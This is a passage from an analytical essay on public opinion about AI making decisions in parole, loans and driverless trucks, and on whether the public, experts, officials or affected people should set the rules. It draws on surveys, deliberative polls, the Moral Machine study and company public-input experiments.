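Baumann and colleagues treat the widening as one of their main findings. There were gaps in 2023 for loans, diagnosis and insurance, but it is less certain that they had widened. Each estimate has a standard error (a typical amount of chance variation) of about 0.1, so the change between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.14. A change would have to reach nearly 0.28 to stand out from chance, and only the change for loans is that large, and only just. The gap for hiring didn't grow at all.

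Knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap either. The team measured digital skill by people's familiarity with technical terms such as phishing and spyware. When it analysed education and digital skill together, education still had a clear effect in 2023, but digital skill did not. A degree brings advantages besides knowledge. For example, graduates are less likely to be refused a loan, so they have less to lose if a machine makes that decision. The British survey is consistent with this, because people on lower incomes saw less net benefit in AI even when they were otherwise similar to richer people.

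The evidence from people who use AI tools is also mixed. Rutgers found daily users almost as worried about AI as everyone else, but daily use is a poor measure of knowledge. When Rutgers asked people which of 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults 48%, while guessing would average 50%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults. Their worry is therefore weak evidence of what a public that really understood AI would think.

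Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its panel by how often people had used AI in the past month, which shows what experience goes with and what it doesn't:

| View, June and July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be good for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
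| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| The government has regulated AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users of AI are much more hopeful about it, as researchers are. Some of that must be because hopeful people use AI more. But on jobs and privacy, heavy users gave practically the same answers as people who never use AI. Researchers differ from the public over jobs more than over almost any other harm, so experience with AI doesn't seem to make people think like researchers. Heavy users are also less hopeful overall than experts. Only 29% of them expected AI to be good for the country over ten years, compared with 56% of Pew's experts in 2024, who were asked about twenty years.

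People in Switzerland and the United States have also learned more about AI, including that chatbots make things up, without coming to like it more. By the second Swiss survey, 96% of people had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, but acceptance had fallen. Gallup found that the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while Americans' views of AI became more negative in the last year of that period.

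A single relevant fact can change people's opinions more than years of general familiarity with the technology. In the drone experiment, about half of the participants changed their view when told that the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians. The phrase "if the public knew more" covers both kinds of learning, but their effects have been quite different.

### Before and after deliberation

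A Deliberative Poll is designed to be a fairer test of the claim about information than the news provides. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the papers in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. A control group skips the discussion, so that the organisers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of other events that week.

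Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a deliberation with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, held with Meta. Participants viewed AI more positively afterwards, most noticeably those who had been unfamiliar with it, and the views of users and non-users ended closer together. This is the best evidence that unfamiliarity accounts for part of the public's negative view of AI.

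But the subject was where chatbots should get their information, whether they should seem human, and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Someone could come to view chatbots more favorably in these respects and still not want one to help decide who gets parole.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. During the discussion, they became open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as the user's approval before the agent completes an action.

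Most of the public already asks for that condition. An agent that must wait for approval only assists a human decision, so the deliberation seems to have moved people from keeping AI out towards letting it help, while they still want humans to make the final decision. If that holds more widely, information would change Americans' views on whether AI should help, on which they split roughly in half, but not their agreement that humans should have the final say.

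The forum's results call for some caution. Six technology companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part, and firms that sell agents have an interest in finding that people will accept them, though outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing papers for balance. People willing to spend hours discussing AI may also be easier to persuade than others, and a questionnaire at the end of a forum can't show what they think a month later.

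The deliberation closest to hiring and loans took place in October 2025. For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make predictions and decisions about people, including at work, in healthcare and in housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. With these sample sizes, a simple comparison of the deliberating and control groups' final answers can detect differences of at least about nine points nationally and 18 in Colorado. It could show a large change in opinion, but not one as small as the Swiss survey recorded.

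### Lasting, shifting or untested

In the table, a difference is lasting if it passed at least two of the three tests and failed none, and shifting if it appeared, disappeared or reversed when people answered again. Some entries combine surveys that used different questions, so those entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Difference | When repeated | In other countries | Among people who know or use AI more | Verdict |
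|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people want AI to help a person decide than to decide alone | Held in Switzerland, 2022 to 2023 | Held in the United States | Held among Microsoft's developers | Lasting |
| AI is less welcome in releasing prisoners than in more routine decisions | Held in Switzerland | Held in the United States, where fewer accept help with parole than with hiring | Untested | Lasting |
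| Researchers expect more benefit from AI than the public | Untested | Held in the United States, Britain and Germany | Smaller for heavy users, but still there | Lasting |
| Graduates accept AI more readily than people with less education | Held in Switzerland, and may have grown | Held for healthcare in the United States | Held after allowing for digital skill | Lasting |
| Democrats and Republicans differ in their confidence in AI | Reversed | Untested | Untested | Shifting |
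| Young and older adults differ in how they see AI | Reversed in the United States | Disappeared in Switzerland | Untested | Shifting |
| French-speaking Swiss are warier than German speakers of AI that ends therapy | Opened in seventeen months | Untested | Untested | Shifting |
| Non-users are gloomier about AI than users | Held in the United States over four months | Narrowed after deliberation in four countries | Untested | Shifting |
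| More Americans than Swiss want AI kept out of loan decisions | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Researchers and the public differ on who should have the last word | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Officials and the public differ on who should have the last word | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

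## Whose preferences should set the rules

People disagree about what machines should be allowed to decide, so any set of rules will go against somebody's wishes. Knowing what people want therefore doesn't settle what the rules should be. There are four common views about who should set them: the public, the people who understand the systems, officials, and the people whom a decision affects most. A country can combine these, for example with a legislature that takes expert advice and gives prisoners a right of appeal. The dispute is mostly over who makes the final decision when the groups disagree.

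### The public, because it lives under the rules

The argument for the public has three steps:

1. People should have a say in the rules they live under.
2. The public has a view about AI, and a poll or a vote can find out what it is.
3. That view should become the rule.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) compares the first step to the old American demand for "no taxation without representation". He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who thought that building an AI doesn't entitle anyone to "a vote larger than anyone else" in how it behaves.

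Another reason some people give for letting the public decide is that crowds are wise. Baum points out that the two reasons conflict. To say that a crowd gets better results, you need a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. Anyone who wants the public to decide because it is usually right should therefore want to overrule it when it is wrong, but someone who thinks people have a right to a say need not.

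*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) makes the more practical argument that ethicists' agreement on how a driverless car should behave in a crash would be useless if citizens disliked the answer and refused to use the cars. This is a good reason to find out what the public thinks, but a weaker reason to follow public opinion, since a good explanation might change people's minds.

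Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, objects that the first step doesn't justify new forms of public participation in AI. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, explain that one of his reasons is that AI never has a pervasive effect on people's lives by itself, because it always works inside an institution that already has the power. On this view, the public doesn't need a separate vote on parole software, since the parole board already answers to the state. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines have their power only because of their algorithms. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to parole boards, which existed long before the software.

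Baum's own objection is to the second step. He argues that society has no single view that a machine could follow, because the result depends on three choices that somebody has to make. These include standing, or whose views count, and measurement, or how to find out what each person thinks. On standing, about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and some democracies don't let convicted criminals vote. On measurement, support for the autonomous drone in the drone experiment rose from 7% to about 61% with a sentence or two about mistakes, so rules taken directly from a poll would depend on the pollster's wording.

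The last choice is aggregation, or how to combine the answers, and different methods can produce different rules from the same opinions. Suppose that of 100 people, 45 want a parole board to decide without software, 35 want software to advise it, and 20 want software to decide while the board oversees it. If the most popular answer wins, the board will use no software. But the 20 would presumably prefer some software to none, so in a head-to-head vote, advice beats the board alone by 55 to 45. Advice also beats letting the software decide, by 80 to 20.

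Baum's argument shows that somebody must choose a fair procedure before asking the public, but it doesn't show that the public should have no say. Every election has the same problem, and few people conclude that countries should stop holding elections. Some conclusions are also the same under almost any procedure. When pollsters offer several levels of human control, very few people choose AI alone. It is therefore easier to justify letting the public veto parole decisions that software makes without human review than letting it decide whether software should advise on parole.

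If public opinion sets the rules, people also have a reason to manipulate it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could deliberately shift society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them. For example, a company that sells parole software could advertise to voters for much less than it would cost to improve its product.

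The third step moves from what people want to what the rule ought to be. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the standard objection that this step commits the naturalistic fallacy, because preferences are facts and adding up facts doesn't establish what is right. People may, for example, prefer something out of prejudice.

A rule can be legitimate without being morally correct. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with very different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the "true" moral principles. One method he considers is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people imagine choosing rules without knowing their own place in society. When choosing parole rules, for example, they wouldn't know whether they would be the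 prisoner, a future victim or a taxpayer.

This defense of the public's claim has a drawback, because a ten-minute questionnaire doesn't measure what people would endorse on reflection. Deliberative Polls come closer to measuring it, but few people take part in them.

### Whom a car should spare

The Moral Machine, an online game built by Awad and colleagues, is the largest attempt to discover what the public wants from a machine. A driverless car's brakes fail, and the user decides whether it stays on course or swerves. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Each session had 13 such accidents, which varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

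More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions. Their strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the chance of sparing old ones. If $p$ is the share of choices between young and old that spared the young, then

$$p - (1-p) = 0.49, \qquad p = 0.745.$$

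Users favored the young in about three out of four choices. They also had weaker but clear preferences for women over men and for executives over homeless people.

Nearly half a million users answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion affected how strong these preferences were, but never reversed them. Preferences varied more between countries, which fell into three broad groups. The users were whoever found the website, not a representative sample, and the countries in the analysis had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each.

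In 2016, while researchers were still debating such dilemmas, the German transport minister appointed a committee to write rules for driverless cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members. A former constitutional court judge led it, and the others included law professors, philosophers, a bishop, the head of a consumer federation, the president of the country's main motoring club, Volkswagen's head of research and a Daimler board member. They heard outside experts, test-drove cars and published 20 rules.

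The commission agreed with the Moral Machine's users that human life comes before animal life. But the users also wanted cars to spare the young, and the commission's ninth rule bans "any distinction based on personal features" such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The rule also forbids offsetting one victim against another, although it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

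Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers must follow the public's preference for sparing children. But they warn that officials who refuse to favour children will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car kills some. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive. Later work nevertheless proposed using the data to automate such decisions by adding up people's opinions.

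The commission was probably right in this disagreement. When Bigman and Gray gave people the option of saying that a car should treat everyone equally, most chose it, so the ninth rule may be closer to public opinion than the 40 million decisions are. Even if most people did want cars to sacrifice the old, the old would have a fair complaint, because a right to equal protection means little if a majority can set it aside.

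The commission's weakness is that nobody elected it, and two of its members worked for companies that stood to sell the cars. Their influence isn't obvious in the crash rules, since the ninth rule also says that those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people, which protects bystanders rather than customers. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits the commission's report with paving the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which forbids cars to weigh human lives by personal characteristics. But he calls the act's treatment of moral dilemmas "(non-)regulation" because it leaves so much of the problem open.

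### The people who understand the systems

Experts have long complained that the public fears the wrong things. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how different groups ranked the dangers of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Only the experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths.

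In *Risk and Reason* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew a political conclusion from research like this. He argued that people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and that when they are frightened they pay little attention to how likely the harm is. He wanted regulators to rely on experts and careful cost-benefit analysis. He thought a government should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes.

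Applied to AI, the argument is that good rules are the ones with the best results, that the public misjudges those results, and that people who understand AI judge them better. Some philosophers defend the first claim. Wielinga and Buijsman quote Sune Holm, who thinks the legitimacy of an algorithm for medical referrals comes down to "the instrumental values of accuracy and fairness". If that is also true of parole, then people who can measure accuracy should largely decide which system to use.

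Slovic disputed the second claim. He thought ordinary people often lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do. They care whether a danger is voluntary, whether they can control it, and whether it could kill many people at once, and a count of yearly deaths leaves these out. Sunstein thought plain error explained more of the disagreement than richer values did. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues answered that people's values shape what they believe about the facts, so a government can't easily respond to one and ignore the other.

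The drone experiment suggests that each side is partly right. About half of the participants changed their choice after learning that the machine made fewer mistakes, as Sunstein would expect, but roughly a third still wanted a human pilot. This is a reason to defer to experts on how often a machine errs, but not on whether a prisoner is owed a human decision.

The claim that AI researchers are the right judges is the weakest of the three. A little arithmetic about parole shows why. Let $p$ be the chance that a prisoner will commit another crime if released. Let $C$ be the harm done by releasing someone who reoffends and $L$ the harm done by keeping someone in prison who wouldn't have. Releasing the prisoner does less expected harm when $pC < (1-p)L$, which means when

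$$p < \frac{L}{L+C}.$$

Someone who thinks a new crime is four times as bad as needlessly keeping a prisoner locked up should release prisoners whose risk of reoffending is below 20%, while the threshold is 50% for someone who thinks the two are equally bad. A prisoner with a 30% risk would stay in prison under the first view and go free under the second. Researchers can estimate the risk, and a good system may estimate it better than any parole board, but researchers' training doesn't equip them to decide how bad a new crime is compared with a needless refusal.

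Even $p$ isn't purely a matter for people who build AI. Such software learns from records of arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police patrol, and a criminologist is more likely than an AI developer to know how misleading those records are. Publix, a German organisation, similarly says that good collective decisions need not only technical expertise but also people who ask who owns the data and what counts as progress.

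Researchers also have biases. In Pew's survey, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, about three times the share of the public who did. Changing the wording of a question shifted researchers' forecasts by 69 years, so experts are susceptible to framing effects too. Their advice is still useful, but these biases are a reason not to let them approve their own systems, just as countries don't let drug companies approve their own drugs.

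Many people in the industry don't claim sole authority to set these rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a "growing consensus" that the developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, shouldn't be the only ones who decide how those models behave.

### Officials, because voters can remove them

Himmelreich prefers better government to mass participation, and would make government's administrative and executive parts more democratic. He thinks new layers of participation duplicate existing institutions, use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, and create moral blind spots of their own. He also thinks they are the wrong remedy for problems such as biased hiring software. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly favours indirect democratic oversight, because direct participation would be costly and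 would put a "heavy civic burden" on participants.

The case for letting officials set the rules rests on accountability. A parole rule has to trade some people's freedom against other people's safety. Officials who make that trade badly can lose their jobs, but voters can't remove researchers or survey respondents.

In practice, officials often don't make the decision where voters can see it. Wielinga and Buijsman cite a study of Dutch local governments in which civil servants often introduced algorithms at their own discretion, without a policy decision by politicians. Laws also leave gaps. Wielinga and Buijsman give the example of a hypothetical law that lets companies build systems that generate text or images only if the output carries a watermark. Such a law wouldn't mean voters had decided that firms may replace their translators with software. The EU's AI Act similarly leaves open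 who makes the decision on a loan.

Himmelreich could accept all of this, because he wants to improve these institutions. If a city council had to vote in public before its benefits office bought fraud-detection software, much of the gap would close without a citizens' panel. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratizing AI that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they accept that it may have real drawbacks.

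The other doubt about officials is whether they know enough. Slightly more than half of the American local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Officials can ask for advice, as the German minister did, but an official who can't judge the advice depends heavily on whoever chose the advisers. Publishing the advice helps because outsiders can then point out its errors. Officials also have their own interests. More of those surveyed opposed than supported AI that chooses and promotes local officials.

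### The people whom a decision affects

Wielinga and Buijsman want the people whom a system affects to have a real part in deciding how to build and use it, because a majority that never expects to apply for parole risks little by voting for bad parole software. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argues that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no say in return. On this account, a prisoner has a claim to be heard even if hearing her doesn't improve the decision.

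Wielinga and Buijsman also cite evidence that people care about more than the result. In a 2019 experiment, Lee and colleagues had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. The algorithm seemed fairer when groups could discuss and change the result, even though 80% of them changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman think being heard made the algorithm seem fairer, but they acknowledge that people may instead have tried the alternatives and found that its answer was already the best.

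That concession matters for parole. A clear record of the alternatives might satisfy people if they only need to see that no better answer exists, but if they need to be heard, someone has to listen and be able to change the decision.

A decision often affects several groups in opposite ways. A parole decision matters a great deal to the prisoner, but it may matter just as much to the person he attacked, who would want him not to live nearby. Giving the larger say to "the people affected" still leaves open how to divide it between them.

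Himmelreich adds that the people with most at stake are often the least able to take part, because they "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital". Wielinga and Buijsman propose paying them. They would also rather have people help decide whether and how to use a system than help design it, since design takes more work and mainly helps the owner. They think it is unfair to ask for participation where it can't be effective, and that officials should then find out about people's needs in some other way.

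A right to refuse a machine avoids many of these problems because it needs no committee. European law already gives people a limited right to refuse solely automated decisions. For connected cars, *What should AI see?* (2022) reports that a European Commission expert group recommended giving users choices beyond "take-it-or-leave-it" consent. But a right to refuse protects people only when they have a decent alternative. A prisoner gains little by refusing the software if they then have to wait a year for a hearing.

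### What companies have done with public input

AI companies have tried asking the public, mostly about how chatbots should behave. In late 2023, *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) listed several such efforts, including an OpenAI grant programme, a forum planned by Meta, and "alignment assemblies" run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an experiment in public rule-making that went as far as training a model. Anthropic gives its Claude models a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to choose between possible answers. Anthropic employees had written the constitution in use at the time. With the Collective Intelligence Project, the company asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals.

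Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or technically infeasible, which left 275. From these, they kept the statements on which both main opinion groups agreed. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities.

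Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two were equally good at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test, most noticeably on disability and physical appearance.

The exercise also illustrates Baum's three choices. Anthropic gave standing only to people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because in a trial run other people had submitted confused statements. The moderators removed a proposal to keep AI from people with a criminal record. The groups disagreed on the hardest question, whether AI should put the common good or individual rights first, so the rule that both had to agree eliminated it. Anthropic acknowledges that these choices were subjective. Each is defensible, but together they gave the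 organisers a good deal of influence over what counted as the public's preferences.

The practical effect was small. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

OpenAI gave grants to ten teams, which designed ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared several assumptions that the teams hardly discussed, and suggested that better forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry.

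OpenAI later ran an exercise itself, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible replies to every prompt. The company then had an AI model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

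OpenAI adopted some of the suggested changes, postponed others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less likely to change more fundamental rules. It acknowledges that it never asked the participants whether the final changes reflected what they had meant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the hope that more people can "help shape" AI, a more modest aim than letting them decide.

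Anthropic and Meta both consulted the public, but each company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to do about them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats such exercises as first steps and proposes a scale of "democracy levels" for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decisions. The real test on any such scale will be a case where the public wants something that costs the company money.

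### Software that advises a parole board

This table applies the four views to two hypothetical cases. In the first, a state is considering software that estimates each prisoner's risk of reoffending and advises the parole board. In the second, a haulage company wants to run trucks with nobody on board. The rules in the table are inferences from the arguments and surveys, since nobody has asked all the groups about these two cases.

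| Who decides | Parole advice | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| The public | No software, or advice only, depending on the question | Allowed after a clear gain in safety, probably with a person able to step in |
| People who understand the systems | Whatever combination of board and software makes the fewest serious mistakes | Allowed once they are safer than human drivers |
| Officials | Advice allowed, with oversight and records | Allowed on approved routes, with a human supervisor |
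| The people most affected | Advice only with the prisoner's consent | A say over routes and jobs, but no individual right to refuse |

The rule the public would set is least certain for parole. Only about a quarter of Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted AI to advise on it, but support would probably be higher if the question included error rates and more options. A legislator who wants to follow the public would have to use her own judgement to choose between those two results.

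Experts might let the software do more than advise. If a trial showed that the board made a worse decision each time it overruled the software, someone who cares only about results would want to let the software decide. The experts' rule and the public's differ most on this point. The choice between $L$ and $C$ also matters most here, because it has to be built into software that decides. If the software only advises, the board can still make that choice case by case.

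Officials would probably allow advice from machines and regulate it, as European law does. American local officials were hostile to AI in sentencing in 2020, but many of the officials who write parole rules have a backlog of cases to clear, which may make them more open to using it.

Prisoners have less influence than most people over the rules for parole software. Many can't vote, and a survey that recruits by post from household addresses doesn't reach them. A right to refuse the software is therefore worth more to them than to most people, but it works only if they have to choose before anyone calculates their score. Suppose instead that they can see their scores first, and that their risks are spread evenly from 0% to 60%, averaging 30%. Everyone below 30% will want the board to see their score. The board will then assume that those who refuse have an average risk of 45%, so everyone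 below 45% will want to show theirs, which raises the average for the rest to 52.5%. Before long only the riskiest prisoners refuse, and the board learns almost as much from a refusal as it would from the score.

Victims might object to any such right, because it lets the prisoner choose the method. Their case would be stronger if the software were clearly better than the board at predicting violence.

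### Trucks with nobody on board

A driverless truck has no passengers, so the Moral Machine's choice between passengers and pedestrians mostly disappears. The people at risk are all outside the truck, so none of them accepted the risk by choosing to ride. They can't opt out individually either, because a cyclist can't choose which trucks she shares the road with. They can only have a say collectively, for example through a town that helps decide which roads the trucks use. But a town that bans the trucks may divert them through the next town.

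Experts have a better claim to authority over self-driving cars than over parole. Police and insurers record crashes whether a person or a computer is driving, so researchers can compare the two fairly. They can't do the same with parole records, which leave out a board's mistaken refusals. The German experts were far more positive about self-driving cars than the public was, and good safety records could settle a fair part of that disagreement.

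The remaining disagreement would be about how safe driverless vehicles must be. The German commission thought that a state may license them only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, and that introducing them may be a duty if they can prevent enough damage. The public might want a much larger improvement. Suppose trucks with human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and driverless trucks would kill 800. Waiting until the machines are twice as safe as human drivers would mean 200 more deaths for every year of delay. A government that chose to wait should have to say so, and it might have a reason, for instance if a single software fault could cause hundreds of crashes on the same day.

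According to Luther, a German law firm, Germany's 2021 act allows driverless vehicles in defined operating areas if a person acts as "technical supervisor" and can intervene in an emergency. This is a loose form of AI decision with human oversight, because nobody could approve every turn of the wheel. The rule is probably close to what the public would accept, though no survey has covered the question.

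How an autonomous vehicle drives also matters when nothing goes wrong. Baum cites a study in which the vehicles' energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed. A haulage company that sets its own trucks' speed will naturally think about delivery times, but other people breathe the exhaust. Some designs would have the trucks learn from their owners, in which case only the owners' preferences would count.

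Drivers may have the most to lose. None of the commission's 20 rules mentions their jobs, and a safety test can't determine what a government owes them. They are in a similar position to the translators in Wielinga and Buijsman's example. A law that allows driverless trucks doesn't by itself mean that anyone has democratically decided the drivers should bear the cost. They can reasonably expect a say in how fast the trucks arrive and who supports drivers financially while they look for other work, though not a veto over machines that save lives.
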